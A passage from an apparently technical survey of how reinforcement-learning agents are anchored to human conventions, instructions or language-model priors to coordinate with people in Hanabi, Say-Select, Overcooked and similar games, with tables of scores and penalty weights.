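*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) examines how well people understand an agent's hints, using 2,040 existing games between people and three older Hanabi agents. Two of the agents choose hints by reasoning about how the person will interpret them, and the third does not. Based on the literal content of the hints alone, the cards people played had a similar chance of failing with all three agents, between 38% and 41%. The plays actually failed 34.4% of the time with the third agent and as little as 14.4% of the time with one of the other two. These agents used no records of human play, so an agent can give hints that people interpret correctly without copying human games.

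## Priors built from natural-language instructions

The anchors in chess, Go, Diplomacy and driving came from records of human behavior, but many tasks have no such records. People who join a group usually learn its conventions by being told, rather than by studying its history. Hu and Sadigh applied this idea in a method called *instructRL*. A person writes a sentence or two about how the agent should coordinate, and a language model turns them into an anchor for the agent's training.

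### How a sentence becomes an anchor

The language model receives the instruction, a short description of the situation *s* and a description of one possible action *a*. From its response, the method derives a rating $f(a,s)$ of how well the action fits the instruction. Once every action has a rating, the anchor is

$$\tau(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta f(a,s)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta f(b,s)}}$$

where β sets how strongly the ratings count. The instruction stays the same throughout training.

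The Q-learning version, instructQ, trains the agent with the same formulas as piKL3 but replaces the human clone with this anchor. Apart from some random exploration, the agent picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + \lambda \ln \tau(a \mid s)$, and its value estimates are computed as if it will choose actions the same way on later turns.

The PPO version, instructPPO, maximises

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\, D(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

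where $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward. Hu and Sadigh print this objective with a plus sign, which would reward the agent for leaving the anchor. Their training loss shows that they meant a penalty, because the agent minimises

$$\sum_t \Big[ -A_t \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \lambda\, D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \tau(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) \Big]$$

Here $A_t$ is how much better the chosen action was than the policy's average in that situation.

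Neither version needs a language model that can play the game, since the agent learns to play well from the reward. But someone has to describe the situations and actions in words, which is easy for a card game and hard for a robot whose actions are joint angles. Hu and Sadigh acknowledge this limitation.

### Say-Select

Hu and Sadigh first tried the method on Say-Select, a small game they designed. Five balls lie in front of Alice and Bob. A random number of them are worth 1 point each and the rest are worth −1, but only Alice can see which is which. On each turn, Alice says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either picks up a ball or quits. Any ball he picks up goes back on the table and is worth −1 from then on. The game ends when Bob quits.

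Most people would probably have Bob pick up the ball whose number Alice says. When no good balls are left, Alice can repeat her last number to tell him to quit. A repeated number can have this meaning because she would never want him to pick up the same ball twice.

The reward, however, does not connect the spoken number 3 with ball 3. If a repeated number means "quit", then any of the 5! = 120 ways of matching numbers to balls earns the same score, and there are other codes in which a number's meaning depends on the one before it. Other-play would not help because it would shuffle the spoken numbers independently of the balls, so no fixed code would work.

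Hu and Sadigh gave Bob the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner". The prompt then gave the number Alice had just said and ended with "So I should select". They used GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, to rate each possible continuation (1 to 5 for the balls, 0 for quitting) by how readily the model predicted it. Bob then trained with Q-learning, using λ = 0.25 and β = 1, while Alice learned without an anchor.

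The prompt contained only Alice's latest number, although Bob's policy could see her last two. The anchor was therefore the same whether or not she had repeated a number, and Bob had to learn from the reward when to quit. Picking up a used ball loses a point and quitting scores zero, so the policy favours quitting unless the anchor makes copying more than $e^{1/0.25} \approx 55$ times as likely as quitting.

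In all ten training runs with Bob anchored, Alice and Bob arrived at the intuitive policy. In the two published examples without an anchor, they also reached the best possible score, but Bob's choices followed no pattern a person would guess. Anchoring only Bob was enough because Alice learned to use whatever code he understood. No people played this game, so the claim that the policy suits people rests on how natural it looks.

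### Two sentences, two Hanabi conventions

Hu and Sadigh tried to produce two opposite conventions on demand in Hanabi. The colour instruction tells the agent to play the cards whose colour its partner points out. If its partner makes any other move, the agent may give a colour hint. The rank instruction is the same, with "rank" in place of "colour".

The language model was GPT-3.5, now several generations old. Each prompt contained the instruction, the partner's last action and a question such as whether to play the card at position B. The method rated the action 1 if the model was more likely to answer "yes" than "no", and 0 otherwise. All five colour hints had the same description, so the anchor could not favour red over blue. Hu and Sadigh collected all 3,852 answers for each instruction before training, so the agent did not need to query the language model while it learned or played.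 The whole project, including tuning the instructions, cost about $200 in fees.

They used only 0 and 1 because the model knew neither the rules nor most of the situation, so its finer judgements had little value, and because they wanted to keep its biases out of the agent. For example, when a partner had pointed out cards A and C as 1s under the rank instruction, the model gave a 4% probability of "yes" to playing card B, but less than 0.01% to playing cards at later positions. The instruction gives no reason to play any of these cards. If the anchor had used the probabilities directly, a weight of λ = 0.15 would have created a preference for card B over the later cards worth at least 0.15 × ln 400 ≈ 0.9 points.

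When the ratings are 0 and 1, adding $\lambda \ln \tau$ amounts to giving each approved action a bonus of λβ, because the denominator of τ is the same for every action. For the Q-learning agents, β was 1 and λ started at 0.15, so following the instruction was worth 0.15 points. Hu and Sadigh halved λ at regular intervals, which reduced the bonus to less than 0.01 points in the last fifth of training. By then, a colour hint was the better way to say "play this", because the partner had learned to read it that way.

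The agents started from a policy trained with the lowest level of off-belief learning, which takes hints literally, rather than from scratch. This policy uses colour and rank hints about equally, so neither convention starts with an advantage. Starting from it also saved computing time and made separate training runs converge on nearly the same policy.

The instructions cost very little in self-play. The table shows average scores out of 25 over three runs each.

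| Training method | No instruction | Colour instruction | Rank instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 23.96 | 23.78 | 23.92 |
| PPO | 24.25 | 24.25 | 24.10 |

Agents from separate runs with the same instruction scored about as well together as with their own copies. But agents without an instruction did too, scoring 23.77 for Q-learning and 24.25 for PPO. The shared starting policy therefore probably made the runs compatible, while the instruction determined which convention they shared.

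To check that the agents followed their instructions, Hu and Sadigh looked at how the agents responded to each other's moves in 1,000 games. The Q-learning agent without an instruction used both colour and rank hints to get cards played, while the instructed agents strongly favoured the type of hint in their instruction. Hu and Sadigh also recorded what an agent knew about each card when it played it. Instructed agents more often knew only the property named in their instruction, either colour or rank.

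All the agents also concentrated on hinting and playing the newest card in the hand, although no instruction told them to. Training determines any conventions that the instructions don't mention.

### Ten people, with and without the instruction

Ten people then played one game with each of three partners, in random order: the Q-learning agent without an instruction, the colour agent and the rank agent. Each person saw the instruction for either the colour agent or the rank agent, but not both. The last column of the table is calculated from the published averages.

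| Partner | Average score | Games lost on lives | Average in the other games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without an instruction | 9.80 ± 3.35 | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden | 7.80 ± 3.23 | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown | 18.70 ± 2.18 | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

Showing people the instruction raised the average score by 10.9 points, or about 2.8 standard errors if we treat the games as independent. The size of the effect is very uncertain because there were ten games per condition. Nearly all of the gain came from having fewer games in which the team lost all three lives and scored zero. Teams that avoided this did about equally well in every condition, so the instruction seems to have helped mainly by preventing disastrous misreadings.

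When people did not see the instruction, the instructed agents did no better than the ordinary one. The 2-point difference in the ordinary agent's favour is well within chance. The training therefore made the agents follow a convention that someone could state in a sentence, not one that people would assume by default. The benefit appeared when the human partner was given the same sentence, so the instruction worked as a prior agreement between the two players.

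This is still useful, and it fits Hu and Sadigh's argument that people coordinate better with a policy they can summarise in words. An agent that mixes colour and rank hints according to the situation is hard to summarise. But no participants in the study received a description of the ordinary agent's habits, so some of the gain might have come from having an accurate explanation of how their partner plays, whatever its policy.

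The players rated how much they agreed that the agent followed its instruction (6.0 out of 7) and that the instruction helped them (6.2). When they knew the instruction, they also found the instructed agents easier to understand, more predictable and more trustworthy.

For comparison, people in the piKL3 study averaged about 17 with agents trained on human games, without being told how those agents played. The two groups of players differed, so the scores are only loosely comparable. Still, they suggest that human data and a shared instruction can each prevent many failures, and that the instruction works only if the human partner cooperates.

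### How good the instruction has to be

Hu and Sadigh compared GPT-3.5's answers with those of a simple program that applies the instruction as a rule, and the answers matched on every question. A designer could therefore have written the same anchor by hand. In this experiment, the language model saved programming work but added no knowledge of how people play.

The wording of the instructions affected the model's answers but had little effect on the trained agents. Removing the quotation marks around key words caused one mistake among the 3,852 answers for each instruction. A shorter instruction, which said only what to do after one type of hint and what to do "otherwise", caused 113 mistakes for colour and 110 for rank, or about 3%. Of the 113, 109 came after the partner had given a rank hint, and some of these answers told the agent to play the hinted cards. These mistakes weakened the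 distinction that the instruction was meant to establish. Even so, when paired with the original agents, agents trained with the shorter version scored only 0.05 or 0.06 points less than the original agents scored with one another.

In another test, Hu and Sadigh flipped a random share of the ratings and paired the resulting agents with agents trained on clean ratings. Scores did not drop noticeably with 10% to 15% of the ratings wrong, because the bonus is small. A wrong rating shifts the comparison between two actions by at most 0.15 points, so the reward corrects any mistake that loses more than that. Beyond 15%, scores fell, at first faster for the rank agents than for the colour agents.

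### A whole rulebook as the anchor

A sentence or two is enough to choose between colour and rank, but experienced Hanabi players share many more conventions. Chirra and colleagues gave a coding agent the beginner level of the H-group conventions, a published system that many human players follow. The agent had two hours to write a program that plays by these conventions and to refine it through practice games. The finished program needs no further calls to a language model. The earlier Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge prompted a language model with the same conventions to choose every move, which is slow and costly.

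These programs followed the conventions but were not especially strong, perhaps because it is hard to write code that tracks everything a long game reveals. The researchers therefore used them as anchors. They trained a neural network by self-play to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SP}}(\pi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\big[-\ln \pi(a_{\text{code}} \mid s)\big]$$

with λ = 0.2, where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SP}}$ is the self-play loss and $a_{\text{code}}$ is the action the program would take.

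When the anchor always picks a single action, the second term equals λ times $D(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$, whereas instructRL uses the opposite direction, $D(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$. With instructRL's direction, the network could never deviate from the program's action, because the anchor gives every other action zero probability.

The table shows results for programs written by GPT-6 Astra. The human proxies come from the coordination challenge, and Hanabi players wrote the convention bot to follow the same H-group conventions.

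| Agent | With its copies | With other runs | With human proxies | With the convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without an anchor | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Program written without the conventions | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| Program written with the conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Network anchored to that program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The network without an anchor learned by the same algorithm as the anchored one, so comparing the two rows measures the anchor's contribution fairly directly. The anchor lowered the self-play score by 0.2 points but raised the score with the human proxies by 10 points and with the convention bot by more than 17. Unanchored networks from different training runs were almost perfectly compatible with each other, but this did not make them compatible with other partners.

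Supplying the conventions raised the programs' score with the convention bot by 8 points and their score with the human proxies by less than 1. For programs written by Claude Fable 5.1, the score with the proxies fell from 19.34 to 18.17. As in the test with ten people, a written convention helped most when the partner had agreed to the same text. The anchored networks scored much higher with the proxies than the programs did, probably because they had some shared conventions and played far better.

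Text can pass on a convention that self-play misses. One example is the *finesse*, in which a player hints at a card that is not yet playable to tell the player in between to play the missing card from their own hand, even though nobody has hinted at it. In three-player games, the unanchored network never completed a finesse. GPT-6 Astra's programs never did so without the conventions, but with them they completed one in 32% of the situations that allowed it. The anchored networks did so in 45%, close to the convention bot's 48%.

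Anchoring helped less in larger groups. In four-player games with the convention bot, the anchored networks scored about the same as the programs. In five-player games, they scored almost a point less (20.03 against 20.91). Training for a higher score had apparently moved the networks away from some of the conventions.

Turning a rulebook into an anchor also requires a capable language model. When GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the weaker models in the study, received the conventions, its programs' self-play score fell from 13.82 to 1.54. For GPT-5.5, the score fell from 16.76 to 11.40. All the partners in these experiments were programs, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people.

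### What language models assume when nobody tells them

A designer who skips the instruction can partly rely on a language model's general knowledge to supply well-documented human conventions. The four models that Chirra and colleagues tested recalled 83% to 89% of the H-group material. This may be why even the programs written without the conventions did far better than the self-play networks when paired with the convention bot.

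Without a well-known convention to recall, the models' defaults are much less reliable. In the light-bulb game of Hayler and colleagues, the player who sees the animal can signal for free, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the partner sees it too. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, so signalling is better than removing the wall only if the partner reads the signal correctly more than 75% of the time. With no agreed code, the sensible choice is to remove the wall and score a guaranteed 5 points.

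Many models signalled anyway. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases, but in only about 5% when told that its partner was an identical copy. Leaving the wall in place would have been reasonable if the copies had shared a code, but they did not, and their scores fell. Newer models are not always better. More reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, while GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

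The defaults also changed with details irrelevant to the game. Renaming the signals or translating the description into German altered what several models did. When models wrote their policies as code, they often matched signals to animals in alphabetical order, which reverses the matching in German because "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat).

Hayler and colleagues' remedy is also a shared text, a short set of principles telling the models to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. With these principles, the models consistently removed the wall. Failures fell in six of nine test games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But in games where the players have to develop a convention as they go, the models became too cautious and kept taking the safe option.

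*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' defaults with people's, using two sets of 14 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had given to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The questions have no correct answer, and players succeed by choosing the same option as someone they cannot talk to. The main comparison covered seven open models, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and measured how often two randomly chosen respondents would match.

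The models matched one another about as often as people did on the Amsterdam questions, but clearly less often on the Nottingham ones. People used cultural associations, while the models tended to choose options that were central in some sense. Letting a model reason for longer did not help. One model often ended its longer explanations by choosing the first option, although the researchers had shuffled the list.

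Asking the models for the option most salient to people made little difference, but asking for the option most *culturally relevant* to people raised the models' agreement with one another to the human level or above. However, the models could be agreeing on options that few people choose, and they can serve as an anchor for human partners only if they make the same choices as people.

Aharon and colleagues came closer to testing this in a bargaining game that paired models with recorded human choices. Each player assigns every disk on a board to one of the two players. If they agree, that player receives the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. When the researchers asked the smaller of two GPT-oss models to choose what would be salient to people, the human side's average payoff rose from 18.8 to 26.4, while the model's own fell from 28.5 to 24.3. The prompt made less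 difference with the larger model, raising the human side's payoff from 32.0 to 33.3. Because the human choices were recorded beforehand, people could not react to how either model played.

Hu and Sadigh's yes-or-no ratings kept most such defaults out of their anchor, because the model only had to apply a rule in its prompt. A designer who instead asks a model for the "natural" move has to check its answers against what the intended partners do.

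### A language model's own answers as the anchor

An anchor made from a language model's opinions can also help answer questions. A model may give one answer when asked directly and reject that answer when asked to judge it. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) treats the two ways of asking as players in a coordination game. A generator secretly receives the word "correct" or "incorrect", with equal probability, and chooses a candidate answer to a question. A discriminator sees the answer but not the word, and guesses which word the generator received. Both receive a payoff of 1 if the guess is right.

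If the question is where Barack Obama was born, the players succeed when "Honolulu" stands for "correct" and "Nairobi" for "incorrect". They succeed equally well with the meanings swapped. The reward makes the players agree, but it contains no information about which answer is true. To break the tie, each player pays for leaving an anchor built from the language model's original answers. The generator maximises

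$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_v \sum_y \pi_G(y \mid v)\,\pi_D(v \mid y) - \lambda_G\, D(\pi_G \,\|\, \tau_G)$$

where *v* is the secret word, *y* is the answer, and $\pi_G$ and $\pi_D$ are the two players' policies. The discriminator's objective has the same first term and its own penalty. The players then update their policies with the piKL-hedge formula from the Diplomacy search, for 5,000 rounds with λ = 0.1.

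With two answers and symmetric anchors, this is equivalent to the earlier matching game with λ = 0.2, because the factor of one half doubles the effective penalty. If both anchors favour Honolulu by 60% to 40%, the players end up choosing it 99.5% of the time. If both favour Nairobi by the same margin, the players become just as confident in that wrong answer. The method can therefore settle disagreements within a model, but it cannot correct a mistake that both ways of asking produce.

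Jacob and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice questions with LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. Their generator's anchor already improves on the model's direct answer, because it compares how likely an answer is under a prompt asking for a correct answer with how likely it is under a prompt asking for an incorrect one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four benchmarks.

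| Benchmark (model size) | Direct answer | Generator's anchor alone | Discriminator's anchor alone | After the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, science (7B) | 47.3 | 56.5 | 42.7 | 58.3 |
| RACE-High, reading (13B) | 47.9 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 62.8 |
| MMLU, mixed subjects (13B) | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 45.1 |
| HHH, helpful and harmless replies (13B) | 60.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

On the science and reading questions, most of the gain over the direct answer came from the better anchor, and the game added another 2 to 4 points. On MMLU, the whole gain came from the game. On the HHH questions, the game did worse than the discriminator alone, because the weaker generator pulled the discriminator away from good judgements.

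Changing the penalty weights to λ = 1 for the discriminator and 0.01 for the generator fixed this and raised accuracy to 70.6%. The discriminator, which is penalised more heavily, stays close to its anchor and the generator adapts to it, much as Diplodocus adapts to opponents it expects to stay close to human habits. But the designer has to know which anchor to trust more.

### Changing the instruction after training

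People who play together can change their agreement at any time, but an instructRL agent follows the instruction it trained with. Hu and Sadigh tried applying an instruction after training. They took the Q-learning agent that had trained without one and added the term $\lambda \ln \tau$ only when it chose its moves. At best, its score rose from 21.86 to 22.04 with the colour agents and from 21.13 to 21.30 with the rank agents. These gains are too small to matter, and its score with copies of itself fell steadily as λ grew.

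KataGo applies a human anchor in the same way, during play and without retraining. That works in Go because the value of a move doesn't depend on players agreeing on what it means. In Hanabi, the value of a colour hint depends on how the partner will read it, and the trained agent's value estimates were still based on a partner who mixes both types of hint. A new convention changes those values, so the agent has to relearn them.

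The experiment also shows that an agent's score with other agents can be a poor guide to its score with people. The ordinary agent, which received no instruction, scored more than 21 with the instructed agents, while people who did not see the instruction averaged 7.8 with them. All the agents had started from the same policy, so they probably still shared many habits that the people had to guess.

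According to *SIL* (2025), robots that take instructions in ordinary language usually interpret them with a model whose parameters stay fixed once it is in use, so the person has to adapt to the robot's interpretation. When people talk to each other, they can work out the meaning together. *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025) presents a collection of dialogues between people playing a cooperative Portal video game. In one example, a player gives a direction without making clear what it refers to, the partner asks for clarification, and they resolve the misunderstanding before continuing.

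Cicero comes closer to this in Diplomacy, where its anchor changes with every message, but it needed a large archive of human conversations to learn how players' messages relate to their moves. Coding agents are slower but don't need such an archive. A group that changes its conventions can have a new program within two hours, although training a network around that program takes longer.

Some of these programs can also settle on a convention during the game without words. On one layout of Overcooked V2, the players must work out what a signal means from whether their deliveries succeed. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra averaged 155 with partners from other runs, while self-play agents averaged −81. The programs adjust to what a partner does, but a person can't explain a new plan to them halfway through a game.

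## How score trades off against human compatibility

In principle, an agent that pays for leaving human play should give up some reward. How much it gives up depends on what researchers measure. Four different quantities go by the names "score" and "human-like":

- *Reward in self-play* is cheap to measure precisely, but the partners share all the agent's habits.
- *Reward with human proxies* is only as useful as the proxies are realistic.
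- *Reward with people* is closest to what a designer wants, but each game takes a person's time, so the samples are small.
- *Prediction accuracy* measures imitation, and a faithful imitator can be a poor partner.

An agent's score and its accuracy at predicting human moves can change independently. A model trained to imitate online Hanabi games averages 19.72 points with a copy of itself when it always takes its most likely action. When Jacob and colleagues had it sample actions from its full probability distribution instead, it averaged only 8.81. Its prediction accuracy was the same either way, because accuracy depends only on the most likely action.

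### Why λ differs from game to game

An anchored agent's policy is proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, so Q and λ affect it only through their ratio. If Hanabi scores were rescaled from 0–25 to 0–1, λ would have to be divided by 25 to keep the same behaviour. This is why Jacob and colleagues used values between 0.5 and 50 in Hanabi but 0.1 or less in Diplomacy, where scores run from 0 to 1.

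Dividing λ by the maximum score does not make its values fully comparable between games. In Hanabi, the best self-play score came at λ = 0.5, or 0.02 when scores are scaled from 0 to 1. In Diplomacy, the best score against six clones came at λ = 0.001, 20 times lower. This is probably because a single turn of Diplomacy seldom changes a player's final share by much, so the differences in Q that matter are small compared with the full range.

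The trade-off also depends on the training objective. HR-PPO, the driving method, weights the reward loss by 1 − λ and the penalty on divergence by λ, so the penalty's weight relative to the reward loss is λ/(1 − λ). This ratio is about 0.06 at λ = 0.06 but 2.3 at λ = 0.7. PPO programs also commonly rescale their reward estimates to a standard size during training, so when they do, λ no longer corresponds to a fixed number of points.

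### A worked curve from Hanabi

Jacob and colleagues also added a human anchor to SPARTA, a search method for cooperative games with hidden information. Their version, piKL-SPARTA, values each action by simulating the rest of the game with everyone following the human clone after that action, and it uses the same clone as the anchor. Hu and colleagues later used a very similar search to build the partner model for piKL3.

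The table shows how accurately the search predicted moves in 4,000 human games and what it scored in 4,000 self-play games in which both players used search.

| λ | Prediction accuracy | Score when players sample their moves | Score when players take their top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3% | 20.23 | 19.98 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.11 | 23.72 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 22.60 | 23.39 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.63 | 22.93 |
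| 5 | slightly below the clone | 18.65 | 22.36 |
| 10 | about the same as the clone | 15.23 | 21.98 |
| Clone alone | 63.6% | 8.81 | 19.72 |

Going from the clone to λ = 10 raises the score and leaves accuracy unchanged within the margin of error. Between λ = 10 and λ = 0.5, the score rises as accuracy falls, and each added point comes with a larger loss of accuracy as λ gets smaller. When players sample their moves, lowering λ from 10 to 2 adds 6.4 points and reduces accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points. Lowering it from 2 to 0.5 adds only 1.5 points and reduces accuracy by another 6.4 percentage points. Removing the penalty altogether then lowers the score by 2.9 points and accuracy by 31 percentage points.

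Much of the gain near the human end comes from playing less randomly. With λ = 10 and sampled moves, the search scores 15.23, while the clone scores 19.72 without any search if it always takes its top choice. The last column removes this effect, and the search at λ = 10 still adds 2.3 points there. Jacob and colleagues found that the search mainly prevented disasters, such as losing the last life, while keeping the clone's signalling habits. Disasters involve differences in Q large enough to outweigh even a strong penalty.

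The search also lost less accuracy in higher-scoring games. At λ = 2, it was 1.2 percentage points less accurate than the clone over all games, but only 0.6 points less in games that scored 20 or more. Strong players' choices may be more like the search's, although selecting games by their final score can distort the comparison.

A moderate penalty raises even the self-play score because it keeps roughly true each searching player's assumption that the partner follows the clone. Without a penalty, both players deviate from the clone, so each plans with a wrong model of the other. With top-choice moves and λ = 0, the team scores 22.78 when one player searches and the other follows the clone, but 19.98 when both search. At λ = 0.5, two searchers score higher than one, 23.72 to 23.07.

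The model that predicts the player's hidden cards has a similar weakness, because it was trained on games between clones. The further play moves from those games, the less accurate its predictions are likely to be. This may be why a penalty helps even when only one player searches. The original SPARTA, which calculates the possible hands exactly, scored 23.49 with one searcher and no penalty, higher than the anchored search with one searcher.

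The gain in self-play therefore comes from staying near the policy that the search assumes, and that policy does not have to be human. Human conventions would help only with partners who use them, and the trials of piKL3 with people were too small to measure that benefit reliably.

### A common set of human proxies

Because tests with people are expensive, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* provides four shared proxies, two for two-player Hanabi and two for three-player. The researchers fitted clones to 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, whose players follow the H-group conventions. They then trained each clone further by self-play with the HR-PPO objective, using the original clone as the anchor and λ between 0.1 and 0.3.

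The further training made the clones much more reliable. With three players, the clones lost all their lives, and so scored zero, in 70.92% of games on average, while the finished proxies did so in 0.27%. With two players, the rate fell from 14.6% to 0.07%. Average scores rose by 3 to 4 points with two players and by 14 to 16 with three, but prediction accuracy fell from 67% to 63% with two players and from 51% to 44% with three.

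The clones seem to have learned the conventions better than their self-play scores indicate. One three-player clone averaged 7.19 with copies of itself and 18.92 with two proxies.

The researchers also checked in other ways that the proxies still play like people. The proxies give hints about as often as people do and have about as much information about the cards they play. In one game the researchers annotated move by move, 88% of the moves followed the H-group conventions, although one player passed up a playable blue 3 on three turns. These checks are fairly coarse and include no games between the proxies and people.

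The archive also overrepresents strong play. Its lowest scores are 1 and 2, so it contains no games in which a team lost all three lives, and its two-player average is 23.09. The hanab.live games that Fukushima and Puphal analysed include such losses, and their average was 18.52. Doing well with the proxies therefore shows that an agent can play with careful, practised partners who know a published system.

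### How strong the penalty has to be

To test the penalty, the researchers trained eight two-player agents from the same clone, changing only λ. Each agent then played 5,000 games with a copy of itself.

| λ | Prediction accuracy | Perfect games | Zero-score games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 2.9% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 4.9% | 0% |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 27.0% | 0% |
| 0.13 | 60.5% | 32.0% | 0% |
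| 0.20 | 63.4% | 36.4% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 31.3% | 0.06% |
| 0.50 | 66.3% | 25.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 23.3% | 2.3% |

The clone predicted 67.4% of actions and averaged 19.53 in self-play. Every agent beat that average, and the best, at λ = 0.13, reached 23.42. The curve has the same shape as piKL-SPARTA's. A penalty that is too strong preserves the clone's blunders, while one that is too weak lowers both score and accuracy. Score trades off against accuracy only between these extremes.

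Starting from the clone was not enough to keep the agents human-like. The agents with λ = 0 and 0.01 did worse with the clone than the clone did with itself, while the others generally did better. This problem did not show in the unanchored agent's self-play scores, which never fell below 13 in 5,000 games. With weak penalties, divergence from the clone kept growing during training, so a value of λ that works in a short run may be too low for a long one.

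A second test removed the penalty from the proxies' own training and had a larger effect. The unanchored three-player agent averaged 3.99 with its copies and 6.93 in mixed teams with a proxy. But the researchers say this collapse did not happen with other training settings, so it partly reflects poor tuning, and the eight-agent comparison is better evidence.

### Entrants with and without human data

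Entrants to the challenge may use 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player human games, and the researchers set aside 1,000 of each for training. According to the organisers' post, AH2AC2, each entrant gets a single run of 1,000 games with the proxies, so nobody can adjust an agent to them by trial and error. The table shows the initial leaderboard. Cross-entropy measures how well an agent predicted human actions in two-player games, and lower is better.

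| Agent | Human games used | Two-player score | Cross-entropy | Three-player score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 | 1.33 | not tested |
| Best response to a clone | 1,000 | 19.41 | 10.82 | 11.89 |
| Best response to a varied population | none | 14.01 | 3.52 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | none | 13.91 | 7.81 | 12.87 |
| Clone with regularised self-play | 1,000 | 12.76 | 0.96 | 14.03 |
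| Self-play | none | 10.16 | 12.60 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | none | 9.91 | not tested | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | none | 5.43 | not tested | 14.38 |
| Clone | 1,000 | 2.12 | 0.86 | 3.31 |

The clone predicted people best and had the lowest score. Off-belief learning had the highest two-player score without using any human games. The method that built the proxies reached only 12.76 when it had 1,000 games instead of 101,096. Half an hour of human data was enough for a useful anchor in driving, where the agent could learn most of the task from the reward. But in Hanabi the anchor has to supply the meanings of hints, and a clone fitted to 1,000 games apparently captures too few of them.

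DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, chose every move from a written description of the game. A summary of the H-group conventions nearly doubled its two-player score, although it still lost all its lives in at least half of its games. With three players, it had the highest score on the leaderboard with or without the conventions. It played only 100 games per setting, and it is now an old model.

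Newer results come from Chirra and colleagues, who tested agents with both the two-player proxies and the H-group convention bot.

| Agent | Self-play | With human proxies | With the convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, not given the conventions | 20.55 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Program by GPT-5.6 Sol, not given the conventions | 21.93 | 15.53 | 7.42 |
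| Network anchored to GPT-6 Astra's convention program | 24.28 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The anchored network scored about two points more with the proxies than off-belief learning did. These scores can't be compared directly with those on the leaderboard. Chirra and colleagues give the proxies' self-play score as 23.80, while the challenge paper gives 22.76, and off-belief learning scored 21.04 in the original test. The two set-ups must have differed.

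Self-play scores were again a poor guide to how well programs played with other partners. GPT-5.6 Sol's programs scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1's when paired with their own copies, but much lower with both kinds of partner. When Chirra and colleagues asked language models to maximise self-play in Overcooked V2, the more capable models wrote programs that scored higher but had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. Strong optimisers seem to be better at finding private conventions when those conventions raise the score.

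### Do the proxies favour agents built like them?

An agent trained with the same human games, colour shuffling and penalty as the proxies may share quirks with them that no person has. The best response to a clone of the full archive did almost as well with the proxies as they do with each other. It may have learned human conventions well, or it may have learned the habits of a clone that closely resembles the proxies.

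There is some evidence against a strong bias. Off-belief learning did well without human games, while the proxies' own training method did badly when it had only 1,000 of them. The anchored networks in Chirra and colleagues' study never trained on recorded human games, and they did equally well with the convention bot, which wasn't built by cloning. But the bot and the proxies draw on the same published conventions, so similar results with both don't show how an agent would do with people who play differently.

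The proxies could also favour agents that lack the rarer human conventions. Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 of the challenge's open games and checked which conventions it kept by using their comparison with the literal reading of hints. For the newest card right after a colour hint, the clone's plays succeeded 59.9 percentage points more often than the literal reading predicted, a slightly larger gap than the strongest off-belief agent's. After a colour hint that pointed to a different card, people's plays succeeded 61.3 points more often than predicted, but the clone's succeeded 5.7 points less often. When the clone played its newest card without any hint about it, the play failed 95.5% of the time.

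A clone of the off-belief agent, trained in the same way on a similar number of games, kept most of its source's conventions. Fukushima and Puphal conclude that cloning loses conventions that seldom appear in the data. But their test may exaggerate the loss. The human clone lost every game with its own copies, so they paired it with the off-belief agent, which doesn't give hints about other cards the way people do. Even a perfect copy of a person would have misread that partner. The other clone didn't have this problem because its partner was the agent it imitated.

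They did not test the challenge's proxies, which learned from about 60 times as many two-player games. When they trained clones on the off-belief agent's games, the clones kept more of its conventions as the data grew from 1,858 to 20,000 games, so the proxies may have kept some of the rarer conventions. If the proxies did not, an agent that uses those conventions would lose points for something a human partner would have understood.

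Chirra and colleagues' results show why one kind of proxy is not enough. Off-belief learning and Claude Fable 5.1's programs looked almost equally compatible with the proxies, but their scores with the convention bot differed by nearly ten points.

### Closeness to a clone is weaker than closeness to people

Even with perfect proxies, a small KL divergence would not guarantee safe or compatible behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) analyses one reason for this. The penalty measures distance from a learned imitation of a trusted person, and where the imitator has little data, it may assign a fair amount of probability to things the person would never do.

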